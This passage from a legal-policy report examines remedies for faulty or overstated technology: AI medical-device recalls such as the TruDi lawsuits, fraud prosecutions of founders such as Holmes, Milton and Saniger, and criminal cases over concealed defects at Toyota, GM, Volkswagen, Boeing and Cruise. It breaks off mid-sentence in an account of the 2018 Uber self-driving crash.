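Two patients who had strokes have sued in Texas. Erin Ralph had a procedure in June 2022 to widen a sinus opening with a small balloon. She alleges that TruDi "misled and misdirected" her surgeon, Marc Dean, that a carotid artery was injured, and that a clot followed. Surgeons later removed part of her skull to give her brain room to swell. Dean performed the same kind of operation on Donna Fernihough in May 2023, and she also suffered a carotid injury and a stroke. She alleges that Acclarent wanted AI in the device "as a marketing tool", ignored Dean's warnings about unresolved problems, and set a goal of only 80 percent accuracy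 for some of the new technology.

Reuters could not verify these claims, partly because a court order keeps the supporting material confidential. Acclarent denies the allegations in both suits and says it only distributed the system. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, says there is "no credible evidence" connecting TruDi or its AI to any injury. The surgeon's role complicates the case for both sides. Dean performed both operations, so a jury could blame his technique, but Acclarent had also paid him more than $550,000 in consulting fees, at least $135,000 of it related to TruDi.

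Acclarent had already recalled some of the systems. In September 2023 it told customers that one software version could show the tip of a curette, a scraping instrument, in the wrong place. This could lead to injuries including a leak of cerebrospinal fluid and damage to the base of the skull. FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall TruDi Navigation System* (2023) covers 141 units and gives the cause as a "Software Design Change". Acclarent told customers to keep the curettes but not to use them with the system until they had installed the next software version.

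The recall makes it more plausible that a TruDi update could mislead a surgeon. It doesn't prove either patient's case, because it came after both operations, concerned a different instrument, and does not mention AI. TruDi came to market through clearance, so the preemption defence for devices with premarket approval should not generally block the suits. The FDA still listed the recall as open in June 2026.

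### Dependence on the maker

Makers found the problem themselves in 96 percent of the device recalls that GAO examined. The FDA found the problem in 145 recalls and formally requested one recall. This is partly good news, since most makers act without an order, and half of the recalled AI-enabled devices in Windecker's sample were recalled within about 14 months. But detection then depends on what makers notice and are willing to report. Of the 43 recalled devices, 22 had no matching problem report or European notice, so outsiders searching those databases would probably have missed the fault.

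A maker that doesn't report problems with its device can delay a recall for a long time. In 2023 an FDA inspector found that a company's warming blankets for hypothermia patients had burned people's skin and that the company had not reported it. The FDA sent a warning letter in March 2024, and the recall began that December. ProPublica and other news organisations found that Philips had not told the FDA about thousands of complaints it received about its breathing machines before recalling them. Neither product was AI-enabled, but makers of AI-enabled devices report under the same rules.

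The maker also decides, at least initially, whether a software update is a recall. Under the FDA's *Recalls, Corrections and Removals (Devices)*, an update that improves performance without reducing a health risk or correcting a violation needs no report. A company that calls the fix for a dangerous error an improvement breaks the rule, but the FDA may never find out. Tesla's unreported emergency-light update raised the same problem for cars. Lee and colleagues could not count updates that makers did not label as recalls, so the true number of safety fixes may be higher than any of the studies suggest.

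Once a company starts a voluntary recall, the FDA reviews its plan but cannot legally require changes to it. Agency officials told GAO that they often lacked the staff to read companies' progress reports or to check in person that hospitals had acted. The agency missed its three-month target for closing completed recalls in 74 percent of cases, so an "open" recall like TruDi's may mean that units remain unrepaired or only that paperwork is unfinished. To warn hospitals sooner, the FDA began a pilot program of early alerts in November 2024 and expanded it in September 2025, according to the trade magazine 24x7. During the government's 2025 cuts, the agency lost about 15 of the 40 AI scientists in the unit that tested device algorithms, according to Reuters. The health department says that it is still recruiting and holds AI-enabled devices to the same rigorous standards as other products.

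The maker of a recalled device usually pays little beyond the cost of the fix. The FDA treats a recall as an alternative to going to court, and a company that corrects its software can keep selling the device unless prosecutors or injured patients take the company to court. The company does not have to repeat the review in which the fault was missed, and a competitor can still cite the recalled device to get its own product cleared.

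Lee and colleagues propose testing devices on patients before sale, or granting clearances that lapse unless the maker supplies confirming data. A lapsing clearance would work more like California's driverless permits, because the maker would have to produce evidence to stay on the market. It could take useful software away from hospitals when a small company can't afford the study. The link between missing studies and recalls is also still too uncertain to estimate how many faults it would prevent.

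## Fraud prosecutions over technology that did not work as claimed

Fraud charges target the people who sold a product for what they said about it, whereas a recall corrects the product and usually doesn't penalize its sellers. Prosecutors can bring fraud charges even if the product never hurt anyone. The two best-documented cases involve Theranos, which sold blood tests, and Nikola, which built trucks. Neither company sold AI, but prosecutors now use the same charges against founders who lie about what their AI can do.

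### What prosecutors must prove

Prosecutors usually charge wire fraud and securities fraud together. For wire fraud, they must prove that the defendant took part in a scheme to obtain money or property through a false statement, that the statement was important enough to influence the victim's decision, and that the defendant intended to defraud. The scheme must also have used at least one electronic communication, such as an email or bank transfer, that crossed a state or national border. Securities fraud has similar elements, but the deception must concern the purchase or sale of an investment, such as shares. Both offences carry up to 20 years in prison.

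The test for importance, called materiality, is fairly easy to meet. Under *Neder v. United States* (1999), the government does not have to show that the victim relied on the false statement. Tesla's FSD buyers lost their class certification over the question of who had seen the company's claim, an obstacle a prosecutor would not face.

Intent is much harder to prove. A founder who sincerely believed a foolish claim is not guilty of fraud, so prosecutors look for signs that the founder knew the claim was false, such as a test report or an instruction to hide one.

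The scheme must aim to obtain money or property. Deceiving a safety regulator usually calls for a different charge, because permission to sell a product is neither money nor property. But the victim need not suffer a financial loss. In *Kousisis v. United States* (2025), a contractor had carried out repairs in Philadelphia as promised but lied about buying supplies from a disadvantaged business. The Supreme Court upheld the fraud conviction although the contractor had not meant to cause a financial loss. By the same reasoning, a company that lies about its software probably can't defend itself by arguing that the software was worth the price.

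### Predictions and sales talk

Many exaggerated claims about technology are not crimes. American courts do not treat "puffery" as fraud because it is vague praise that no sensible buyer would take as fact. In 2008 a federal appeals court ruled that optimistic corporate statements do not by themselves show an intention to mislead investors, according to Reuters' *In Tesla Autopilot Probe, US Prosecutors Focus on Securities, Wire Fraud*.

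A founder's claim that an app is the smartest on the market is puffery. If the founder says the app will work without human help next year, a prosecutor has to prove that the founder did not believe it or knew of facts that made it hopeless. But if the founder says the app already completes 95 percent of orders without human help, the prosecutor can use the company's own logs to prove the claim false. Founders can therefore avoid much of the legal risk, and may raise just as much money, by promising a capability instead of claiming to have it.

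### Why the victims are usually investors

A venture capital fund typically receives a written pitch, questions the founder, gets answers by email and then wires millions of dollars, so a jury can trace a payment back to a false statement. Users usually pay far less and learn about the product from advertisements that the founder may not have written. They may even get what they paid for, if the company secretly does the work by hand.

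Investors also have their own regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which often brings a civil case alongside the criminal one. Prosecutors therefore often build a case around people who lost money and leave out people the product endangered.

### Theranos

Elizabeth Holmes founded Theranos in 2003 and told investors that its analyser could run a broad range of tests on a few drops of blood. The company raised more than $700 million. *The First Real Test* (2026), by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, summarises the SEC's allegations that the device could perform only a limited number of tests and that Theranos ran most samples on modified commercial machines. From 2013 the company sold tests to the public, mainly in Arizona, through Walgreens pharmacies.

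Journalists and a laboratory regulator stopped the testing. In October 2015 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the technology did not work as claimed. In January 2016 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, the federal agency that certifies laboratories, told Theranos that problems at its California laboratory put patients in immediate jeopardy. That spring Theranos voided two years of results from its own device. In July the agency announced that it would revoke the laboratory's certificate and bar Holmes from owning or running a laboratory for two years. Theranos closed its laboratories in October 2016.

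The SEC sued in March 2018. Holmes settled without admitting the allegations, paid $500,000, accepted a ten-year ban on running a public company, and gave up 18.9 million shares and her voting control. In June 2018, 20 months after the testing stopped, a grand jury indicted her and Ramesh "Sunny" Balwani, the company's former president, for defrauding investors and patients.

At trial Holmes argued that she had believed in the technology and that failure is not a crime. This is the natural defence to a charge of overstating a product, and it might have worked if prosecutors had relied only on her predictions. But she admitted on the witness stand that she had added the logos of Pfizer and another drug company, without their approval, to reports praising Theranos's technology. Optimism could not explain the logos, because they concerned a present fact.

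In January 2022 the jury convicted Holmes of conspiring to defraud investors and of three counts of wire fraud, involving transfers of more than $140 million. It acquitted her on all four counts it considered of defrauding patients, and could not agree on three other counts of defrauding investors. One likely reason she was convicted only of defrauding investors is that she dealt with them herself, while patients dealt with Walgreens and saw advertisements.

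A separate jury convicted Balwani, who had overseen the laboratory, on all 12 counts that July, including those concerning patients. So a jury may accept patients as victims of fraud if it can connect the defendant closely enough to the test results.

The judge sentenced Holmes to 11 years and three months and Balwani to nearly 13 years, and ordered them to repay $452 million, mostly to investors. In February 2025 the Ninth Circuit upheld the convictions, sentences and repayment order. Holmes had objected that former Theranos scientists gave expert opinions without qualifying as experts. The judges agreed that some of the testimony was improper but thought it made no difference because the other evidence was strong enough. The Supreme Court later declined to hear Balwani's appeal, according to Law360's *Justices Won't Hear Ex-Theranos Exec's Conviction Challenge*.

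Patients recovered money through civil cases. In April 2017, more than a year before the indictment, Theranos agreed with Arizona's attorney general to refund $4.65 million to about 76,000 customers in the state. Walgreens agreed in 2023 to pay $44 million in a class action brought by patients. By then Theranos had dissolved and had almost nothing left to pay them.

### Nikola

Trevor Milton's company, Nikola, planned to sell trucks powered by batteries and hydrogen. According to the SEC, before Nikola had produced a commercial product, he used tweets, media appearances and a promotional video to give investors the false impression that it had passed key technical milestones. The prototype in the video seemed to be driving along a road but was rolling down a slope.

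Nikola's shares began trading publicly in June 2020. In September, Hindenburg Research, an investment firm that had bet on the share price falling, published an exposé of the video and other claims, and Milton resigned that month. In November, General Motors backed out of a plan to build Nikola's Badger pickup, and Nikola cancelled the truck and refunded customers' deposits. Prosecutors charged Milton in July 2021.

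In October 2022 a jury convicted Nikola founder Trevor Milton of one count of securities fraud and two of wire fraud, and acquitted him of a second securities fraud count. Many of the victims were small investors whom he had courted on social media and television. A judge sentenced him to four years in prison in December 2023 but let him stay free during his appeal. President Trump pardoned him in March 2025, before he had served any of the sentence.

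Nikola continued to operate without its founder, Milton. In December 2021 it agreed to pay the SEC $125 million, and around the same time it began delivering battery trucks to customers. It recalled the trucks in 2023 because of a fire risk and filed for bankruptcy in February 2025 after years of losses. The prosecution therefore did not take Nikola's trucks off the market. Customers got working trucks only after Milton had left, which suggests that removing the person who made the claims is sometimes a better remedy than removing the product.

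Milton's pardon has not ended the civil cases. Law360's *Ex-Nikola CEO's Pardon Doesn't Let Him Beat Investor Suit* reported that an Arizona federal judge ruled in September 2026 that investors could still sue him over similar claims. *The Sins Not Even Trump Can Pardon* (Lewis, 2026) reported that he also failed to overturn a $167.7 million arbitration award that Nikola won against him. Another judge refused to let him use the pardon to save a claim of nearly $70 million in Nikola's bankruptcy.

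### Nate

Albert Saniger founded Nate in 2018. Its app offered to complete a purchase on any shopping website with a single tap, using AI to pick the size, enter the address and pay. He told investors that it worked "without human intervention" except in rare difficult cases, and raised more than $40 million.

In April 2025 federal prosecutors in New York charged Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate, with one count of securities fraud and one of wire fraud. They allege in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme* that the app's automation rate was "effectively zero" and that hundreds of contractors in a Philippine call center completed the purchases by hand. According to the prosecutors, Nate had bought AI technology from another company and hired data scientists to improve it, but the software never completed purchases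 consistently.

Shoppers who ordered sneakers presumably got them, so few would have had reason to complain. But the investors had paid for automation, which may let a company grow quickly at little extra cost, while a company that relies on a call center must hire more people as it grows.

The alleged concealment is the strongest part of the case. Prosecutors allege that Saniger restricted access to the dashboard showing the automation rate and called the figures a trade secret. They also allege that he had the contractors handle investors' test orders first, to make the app seem fast, and told them to remove Nate's name from their social media. If prosecutors can prove this, he will find it hard to argue that he was merely optimistic.

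Presto, which sold AI to restaurants, was treated much more leniently for a similar claim. It also told investors that its product removed the need for human labor when people were still completing transactions. In January 2025 the SEC settled with Presto for negligent fraud and imposed no penalty. In *Evolution of AI Washing Enforcement*, Cohen, Pérez Klein and DeNault, whose law firm represented Presto, take the harsher treatment of Saniger as a sign of prosecutors' growing confidence with AI cases. But the allegations also differ. Presto failed to disclose the human labor, while Saniger allegedly went to some lengths to hide it, which is the kind of evidence prosecutors need for a criminal charge.

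Saniger pleaded not guilty in December 2025 and was allowed to live in Spain on a $250,000 bond, according to MLex's *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges* (2025). The court scheduled pretrial motions for September 2026 and a conference for 5 November, so a verdict is unlikely before 2027. Quinn Emanuel calls the prosecution the first case over AI claims to head towards a trial. Earlier cases ended in settlements or guilty pleas, which left the limits of the law unclear.

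### Other prosecutions of AI companies

In several other cases, prosecutors charged defendants mainly with lying about money. Kubient sold software called KAI that it said used AI to detect fake views of online advertisements. The SEC alleged that Kubient's chief executive, Paul Roberts, had fabricated KAI's results. He pleaded guilty in a criminal case over accounting fraud, and a judge sentenced him to a year and a day in prison.

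Joanna Smith-Griffin, the founder of AllHere, faces a similar mix of claims. Her company built a chatbot for the Los Angeles school district, which switched it off in June 2024 as AllHere was collapsing. In November 2024, prosecutors charged her with securities fraud, wire fraud and identity theft, alleging that she had inflated the company's revenue and customer list (U.S. Department of Justice's *CEO Of Artificial Intelligence Startup Company Charged With Defrauding Investors* (2024)).

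iLearningEngines sold what it called an AI platform for workplace training. In April 2026 prosecutors charged its former chief executive, Harish Chidambaran, and its former finance chief. They alleged that at least 90 percent of the $421 million in revenue that the company reported for 2023 was fake. It allegedly signed contracts with sham customers and sent investors' money to them, and they then paid it back as though they had bought something. The press release presented this as a fraud on excitement about AI. But as the law firm Debevoise points out in *DOJ Signals AI Prosecution Priorities with Charges Against AI Technology Company Executives* (2026), the charges do not concern the software at all.

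Three weeks before prosecutors unsealed that indictment, Chidambaran's lawyers at Miller & Chevalier (2026) announced that a judge had dismissed an investor class action against him because the investors had not alleged specific enough facts to suggest that he meant to deceive them. Federal law generally requires investors to allege such facts before they can demand the company's documents, but a grand jury can demand documents without meeting that requirement. A criminal case over a hidden fraud can therefore succeed where a civil one fails, even though the standard of proof is higher.

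PGI Global took in about $198 million worldwide by selling memberships in an AI "auto-trading" platform that did not exist. In February 2026 a judge sentenced the man behind it to 20 years in prison, according to Nisli (2026). Delphia and Global Predictions, two investment advisers that advertised AI abilities they did not have, paid civil penalties of $225,000 and $175,000 in the SEC's 2024 cases. Nobody at either firm faced criminal charges in those cases.

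### The inquiry into Tesla

Tesla is the largest company whose AI claims have drawn a criminal inquiry. In October 2022 Reuters reported that Justice Department prosecutors in Washington and San Francisco had spent more than a year examining whether Tesla had misled consumers, investors and regulators about its driver assistance technology. A former federal prosecutor told Reuters that charges would require strong evidence of a deliberate attempt to mislead (Hetzner, 2022, *Tesla may have hidden a federal criminal investigation into its self-driving tech*).

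A year later Tesla confirmed in a securities filing that the department had sent it subpoenas and requests for documents about Autopilot and FSD (Hetzner, 2023, in *Elon Musk's Tesla subpoenaed over its FSD self-driving feature*). By May 2024, according to Reuters, prosecutors were looking at possible wire fraud against consumers and securities fraud against investors. They were still reviewing a large volume of documents and were far from a decision.

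Some of the evidence would help prosecutors. A caption in a 2016 Tesla video said of the person in the driver's seat, "He is not doing anything. The car is driving itself." This is a claim about the present. A Tesla engineer later testified that the video was meant to show the technology's potential and did not accurately portray what it could do at the time. If Tesla's executives knew this when they published it, the video looks a little like Nikola's video of its truck rolling down a slope.

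But prosecutors also face serious problems. Tesla told drivers to stay ready to take over. Many of Musk's best-known statements were predictions, and he has admitted to being too optimistic. Tesla's lawyers argued in 2022 that "mere failure to realize a long-term, aspirational goal is not fraud". The investors who sued over similar statements lost on appeal in 2025. Prosecutors generally have five years to charge wire fraud and six to charge securities fraud, so a case about the 2016 video would now have to rest on its later use or on a scheme that continued after it.

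Tesla's annual report of January 2026, the latest public account of the inquiry, does not make clear whether it is active, stalled or over. The report lists the Justice Department among the agencies that regularly request information from Tesla, and Autopilot, FSD and Tesla's robotaxis among the topics. Unlike in 2023, Tesla did not connect the department to any particular topic. Tesla also wrote that, to its knowledge, no agency had concluded in any ongoing investigation that wrongdoing occurred. Prosecutors have brought no charges, and Tesla has sold FSD throughout.

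### Most products were gone before the charges

| Company | What happened to the product | Criminal charges | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theranos | Blood testing stopped in October 2016 | June 2018, 20 months later | Press reports and a laboratory regulator |
| Nikola | Badger pickup cancelled in November 2020; other trucks on sale until the bankruptcy | July 2021, 8 months after the cancellation | General Motors' withdrawal, after a hostile research report |
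| Nate | Company collapsed in 2023 | April 2025, about two years later | Business failure, after a critical news article |
| AllHere | Chatbot switched off in June 2024 | November 2024, 5 months later | Business failure |
| iLearningEngines | Company filed for bankruptcy in December 2024 | April 2026, 16 months later | A hostile research report, then bankruptcy |
| Tesla | FSD still on sale | None | Not applicable |

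No indictment in these cases took the product off the market. Prosecutors tend to act late because a company's collapse often reveals the fraud, and because proving intent means reading years of emails. The pattern may also reflect which cases prosecutors choose. A failed company leaves behind angry investors and former employees who are willing to testify. If an exaggerated claim later comes true, there may be no obvious loss and nobody asks for a prosecution.

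This delay would matter a great deal for a dangerous product. In 2016 the laboratory regulator protected patients who relied on Theranos, but the criminal case came too late to protect them.

### What prison threatens

A company can pay damages out of its own funds, and its insurance often covers its executives' legal costs and settlements. But founders have to serve prison sentences themselves. Holmes agreed in her SEC settlement to pay $500,000 and give up control of a company that was already failing, while in the criminal case she was sentenced to more than 11 years in prison. Prison also matters to founders who have no money left and would hardly be affected by a large civil judgment.

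The sentences described above range from a year and a day to 20 years. Federal sentencing guidelines tie punishment for fraud closely to the financial loss, so a founder who raised $500 million on a harmless app may face a longer sentence than one who raised $5 million on a dangerous medical test. Fraud law is therefore poorly suited to improving safety, because it punishes founders mainly for what they tell investors and much less for what their products do to users.

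### Pardons and priorities

Prison deters less if a convicted founder can hope for a pardon. Milton's pardon also ended prosecutors' attempt to make him pay shareholders more than $600 million in compensation. *Victims furious as staggering hidden price tag of Trump's booming pardon spree* (Gettys, 2026) describes a CBS News review of more than 160 clemency orders issued between January 2025 and October 2026. The orders wiped out about $119 million that courts had ordered defendants to pay victims, and ended requests for another $666 million before judges could rule. Milton's case probably accounts for most of the second figure. House Judiciary Democrats (2026), political opponents of the president, put the total cost in restitution and fines at nearly $1.7 billion, compared with about $1.1 billion in the CBS review.

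ABC News' *Elizabeth Holmes asks Trump administration to commute her prison sentence* (2026) reported that Holmes had asked for a commutation, which would shorten her sentence without erasing the conviction, and that she had almost six years left to serve in January 2026. That September, *Elizabeth Holmes reportedly approved to move to halfway house next year* (Faheid, 2026) reported that she would move to a halfway house in August 2027.

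A pardon does not cancel private claims, so a founder with political connections may now have more reason to fear investors' lawsuits than prison, which is usually seen as the stronger threat. These lawsuits would not help the public much, though, because investors can sue only over their own losses.

Changes of government also affect which cases prosecutors bring. The Federal Trade Commission's withdrawal of its Rytr order showed that an administration keen on AI may undo consumer cases. Investor fraud cases have been less affected so far. The Saniger indictment and the iLearningEngines charges both came after President Trump returned to office, and the SEC has set up a unit whose work includes AI fraud. Officials argue that such fraud drives investors away from honest AI companies, so these prosecutions fit a policy of promoting the industry.

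A case against Tesla would be a harder test of that policy, because Musk was one of the largest donors to President Trump's 2024 campaign and then worked in the administration. There is no public evidence that these ties influenced the inquiry, which had run for more than three years under the previous administration without a charge. The weaknesses in the evidence could explain the outcome on their own.

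## Criminal cases over concealed defects in cars and aircraft

A prosecutor can in principle charge the maker of a car or an aircraft with homicide when its product kills people. An Indiana prosecutor tried this against Ford in 1980 and lost. The largest American cases since then have accused makers of hiding a danger, which is easier to prove than causing a death.

### The Pinto trial

On 10 August 1978, a van ran into the back of a 1973 Ford Pinto near Goshen, Indiana. The Pinto's fuel tank ruptured, and the fire killed three teenagers, Judy and Lynn Marie Ulrich and their cousin Donna. Two months earlier, Ford had announced a recall of 1.5 million Pintos because of the tank, according to Time's *A charge of company crime*. A county grand jury indicted Ford for reckless homicide, which generally means causing a death by consciously ignoring a serious and unjustifiable risk.

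The prosecutor, Michael Cosentino, argued that Ford had known the tanks were likely to rupture and had decided, after weighing the costs, not to fit a $6.65 part that would have helped to protect them. But he could not ask the jury to convict Ford for the design, because Ford had built the car before the Indiana law he was using took effect. Steinzor (2015) explains in *(Still) “Unsafe at Any Speed”* that a judge allowed the charge only for recklessly failing to repair the car or warn its owners in the 41 days before the crash.

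The trial judge, Harold Staffeldt, then restricted the evidence to Pintos built in 1973, which excluded much of Cosentino's evidence. During the trial, he said in open court that he may have wrongly admitted a lot of evidence, and he refused to admit several documents Cosentino considered crucial, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Judge in Pinto crash case admits making key errors*.

Ford's lawyers argued that the Pinto was no worse than its competitors, and a former head of NHTSA called it "very conventional". Two defense witnesses said Judy Ulrich had told them shortly before she died that her car was stopped when the van hit it. The prosecution's eyewitnesses had put the impact speed at no more than 35 miles per hour. If the Pinto was stopped, the impact speed was closer to 50, which Ford said no small car could survive (Time's *For Ford, for Petersen—and for victory in a Pinto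 trial*).

The jurors first voted eight to four for acquittal, and the last holdout agreed to acquit after about 25 hours. Some of them said afterwards that they did not think the Pinto was safe but that the evidence was too weak to convict, according to *Ford Pinto Trial 45 Years Later* (2025), a local history.

Ford faced a fine of at most $30,000 and reportedly set aside $1 million for its defence, while the prosecutor, Cosentino, had a trial budget of $20,000. Ford worried about the nearly 40 Pinto injury suits still pending, since a conviction could have encouraged juries to award punitive damages.

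In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company* (1978), a California jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages, on top of compensation, over a Pinto fire that killed the driver and severely burned a passenger, Richard Grimshaw. The judge cut the punitive damages to $3.5 million, and an appeals court upheld that figure in 1981. Grimshaw's lawyers could show the jury Ford's crash tests and cost calculations, and they had to meet only the civil standard of proof, which is lower than the criminal one. Ford later settled related suits.

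The civil verdict may also have done more than the homicide charge to get the cars fixed. Ford announced its recall four months after the verdict and a month after NHTSA initially found that the tank was defective. The homicide charge came after the recall, so it could not have prompted it.

*State of Indiana v. Ford Motor Company Revisited* (2002), based on interviews with 22 participants and observers, concluded that the prosecution had a lasting impact even though Ford was acquitted. But few local prosecutors have brought similar cases. Steinzor notes that they are inundated with street crime, which leaves most corporate safety cases to the federal government.

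### Charging the lie

Federal law has no general crime of selling a dangerous car, but the Motor Vehicle Safety Act allows up to 15 years in prison for anyone who, intending to mislead NHTSA, fails to report a defect that has killed or seriously injured someone. Prosecutors have relied more on wire fraud, which doesn't require proof that the defect caused any particular death. They may be able to use a company's internal records to show that it knew a public assurance was false.

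In 2007 NHTSA was investigating whether floor mats could trap the accelerator in several Toyota and Lexus models. Toyota found that some of the cars had features that made this more likely. It kept the results to itself and negotiated a recall of 55,000 mats but no cars. Its employees celebrated having avoided a repair that might have cost more than $100 million, according to *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charge Against Toyota Motor Corporation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York.

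In August 2009 a floor mat trapped the accelerator of a Lexus near San Diego, and the crash killed a family of four. Toyota recalled eight models and told the public it had dealt with the "root cause", but its engineers knew that the Corolla, which it had not recalled, was one of the models most prone to the same fault. Toyota was also hiding a separate problem with accelerators that stuck partway down. That October it cancelled a planned change to the pedals of American cars and told staff not to put the cancellation in writing, so that NHTSA wouldn't find out.

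In March 2014 prosecutors charged the company with one count of wire fraud for misleading consumers. They deferred the case for three years in exchange for $1.2 billion, an admission of the facts and an independent monitor. When Judge William Pauley accepted the agreement, he called the facts a "reprehensible picture of corporate misconduct" and urged prosecutors to keep pursuing the individuals responsible (The Washington Times, 2014), but they charged none.

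The case did not settle whether Toyota's software was also at fault. NHTSA had only two electronics specialists among its 125 engineers, so it asked NASA to examine the cars, and NASA found no fault in the electronics that explained the acceleration. In 2013 an Oklahoma jury heard experts criticise the throttle software and held Toyota liable for a fatal Camry crash. The company settled before the jury could set punitive damages. Prosecutors avoided this dispute by charging Toyota over its statements about mats and pedals, and a prosecutor who suspects that an AI model is defective may well charge the company over its statements too.

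Ray DeGiorgio, an engineer at General Motors (GM), approved an ignition switch that turned too easily. A knock from the driver's knee could shut off the engine and disable the airbags. By 2005 GM's engineers had reports of cars stalling, but they gave the problem the lowest severity rating. A bulletin to dealers avoided the word "stall", which inside the company suggested a safety recall. DeGiorgio later had the supplier strengthen the switch in new cars without changing its part number, so GM's investigators did not realise that older cars had a different switch. Experts for the plaintiff in an injury suit found the change by taking switches apart and comparing them.

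GM recalled the first cars in February 2014. In September 2015 it agreed to pay $900 million under a deferred prosecution agreement, on charges of hiding the defect from NHTSA and defrauding consumers.

Takata, a Japanese supplier, pleaded guilty to wire fraud in 2017 for giving carmakers false test data about airbag inflators that could explode and spray metal into the car. Volkswagen pleaded guilty to criminal charges the same year. Its engineers had written software that fully activated its diesel cars' pollution controls only during emissions tests. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides.

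| | Toyota | General Motors | Takata | Volkswagen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | Cars that accelerated by themselves; four killed near San Diego, and up to 89 deaths possibly linked | Engines and airbags that cut out; 124 deaths accepted by GM's compensation fund | Exploding airbags; 28 US deaths by 2024 | Excess pollution, with no identifiable individual victims |
| When the firm knew | 2007 (mats), 2009 (US pedals) | Stalling by 2005; airbag failure by 2012 | About 2000 | 2006, when it designed the software |
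| Recall | Mats in 2007; cars from 2009 | 2014 | From 2008, with the largest from 2014 | Buyback from 2016 |
| Main US civil payments | Over $1bn settlement with owners; over $66m in NHTSA penalties | About $595m from the fund; $575m to settle investor and injury suits; $35m NHTSA penalty | $70m NHTSA penalty; carmakers paid owners about $1.5bn | Up to $14.7bn over 2-litre cars; $1.5bn in civil penalties |
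| US criminal payment | $1.2bn | $900m | $1bn, of which $25m was a fine and the rest restitution | $2.8bn |
| Resolution | Deferred prosecution, 2014 | Deferred prosecution, 2015 | Guilty plea, 2017 | Guilty plea, 2017 |
| People convicted | None | None | None; three executives charged, all in Japan | Two in the United States; others in Germany |

### Volkswagen's buyback

Volkswagen's civil settlement removed hundreds of thousands of cars from American roads. In 2016 the company agreed with the federal government, California and the owners to buy back about 475,000 two-litre diesels, or to fix them if regulators approved a repair. Owners who sold received what the car had been worth before the scandal, plus at least $5,100. Volkswagen had to pay more if it did not buy back or fix 85 percent of the cars by June 2019.

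Several things made this possible. Volkswagen had obtained the cars' Clean Air Act certificates by cheating, so the cars had never qualified for sale, and the government could demand a remedy for every one without proving that any had hurt someone. No approved repair existed when the parties settled, which ruled out the usual recall. The owners had also paid extra for a "clean" diesel and could sue together for that loss.

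Volkswagen's guilty plea of January 2017 covered conspiracy, obstruction of justice, and false statements to import the cars. It brought a fine, three years' probation and an outside monitor, but by then the criminal court had little left to remove from the market. The company had stopped selling the diesels in September 2015, when the Environmental Protection Agency made the cheating public, and owners were already returning their cars under a buyback that a judge had approved.

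An order like this would suit an AI product whose abilities were overstated, because it repays buyers and withdraws the units. But Tesla's FSD has no equivalent of the emissions certificate, and the company has always been free to sell it.

### Boeing's flight software

Boeing's 737 Max had flight software called MCAS, which automatically pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the plane was pitched too steeply. The software relied on one sensor at a time, and when that sensor gave wrong readings, it pushed the nose down repeatedly while the pilots fought to bring it back up. Two planes crashed, one off Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people.

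Aviation regulators grounded the Max within days of the second crash. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) acted on 13 March 2019, after China and Europe, and lifted its order in November 2020. By then Boeing had changed the software to compare two sensors, and the FAA had required new pilot training. The grounding cost Boeing roughly $20 billion.

Prosecutors charged Boeing in January 2021, after the Max had returned to passenger service. The company admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group that decides what training pilots need, and as a result the manuals and training materials left out MCAS. The charge was conspiracy to defraud the United States, which covers obstructing a government agency by deceit and does not require a scheme to obtain money. Under a deferred prosecution agreement, Boeing was to pay $2.5 billion, including $1.77 billion for airlines,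 $500 million for the victims' families and a criminal penalty of $243.6 million. The penalty was a little over 1 percent of the cost of the grounding.

Prosecutors charged only one individual, Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737. They accused him of wire fraud, arguing that he had deceived the FAA and so helped Boeing obtain the airlines' money. His lawyers said that he was a scapegoat and that Boeing's engineers had not told him about a change that made MCAS more powerful. A Texas jury acquitted him in March 2022. The acquittal shows a difficulty with charging one employee over a complex system, since the person who spoke to the regulator may not have known what the engineers knew.

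In October 2022, Judge Reed O'Connor ruled that the people killed in two 737 Max crashes were victims of the crime Boeing had admitted. This gave their families a right to be heard, but no power to stop a settlement. In May 2024, four months after a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines Max in flight, the Justice Department found that Boeing had broken its 2021 deferred prosecution agreement by failing to run an adequate anti-fraud programme. Boeing agreed to plead guilty. O'Connor rejected the deal that December, largely because of its terms for choosing an outside monitor, according to his opinion.

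The next deal was more lenient. Fortune (2025) reported that in May 2025 the department offered Boeing a non-prosecution agreement worth $1.1 billion, including $445 million more for the families, which spared the company a conviction that might have threatened its federal contracts. Boeing could also choose its own compliance consultant. O'Connor dismissed the charge on 6 November 2025, although he wrote that the agreement "fails to secure the necessary accountability", according to Claims Journal's *Boeing Avoids US Criminal Charge in 737 Max Jet Crash Case* (2025). FlightGlobal reported that he believed he had no authority to continue a case merely because he disagreed with the prosecutors.

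The families appealed and lost in March 2026, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's official record of the case, *United States v. The Boeing Company*. The appeals court held that the families could no longer challenge the 2021 agreement because Boeing's breach had ended it. It also held that the victims' rights law did not let the court review the substance of the dismissal. Boeing received a second agreement and was not convicted.

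### Cruise's incomplete report

The criminal case against the robotaxi company Cruise concerned a false crash report. After a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco in October 2023, the company sent NHTSA a written report that did not mention the dragging. In November 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted the false report to influence the agency's investigation. It paid a $500,000 fine under a three-year deferred prosecution agreement and promised to cooperate and improve its safety compliance. Prosecutors charged no individuals.

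The case matters for other robotaxi companies, even though the fine was tiny compared with what General Motors had spent on Cruise. Regulators learn about most crashes from the operators, so a false or incomplete report can keep a dangerous car on the road. In this case, prosecutors treated such a report as a crime without having to show that the software was defective.

### Charging the driver

Local prosecutors have charged the human at the wheel when automation failed on the road. In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The software had detected her more than five seconds before the impact but kept reclassifying her, and it was not designed to account for pedestrians outside crosswalks. Uber had also disabled the car's built-in emergency braking whenever its own system was driving. The safety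 driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been streaming a television show on her phone.

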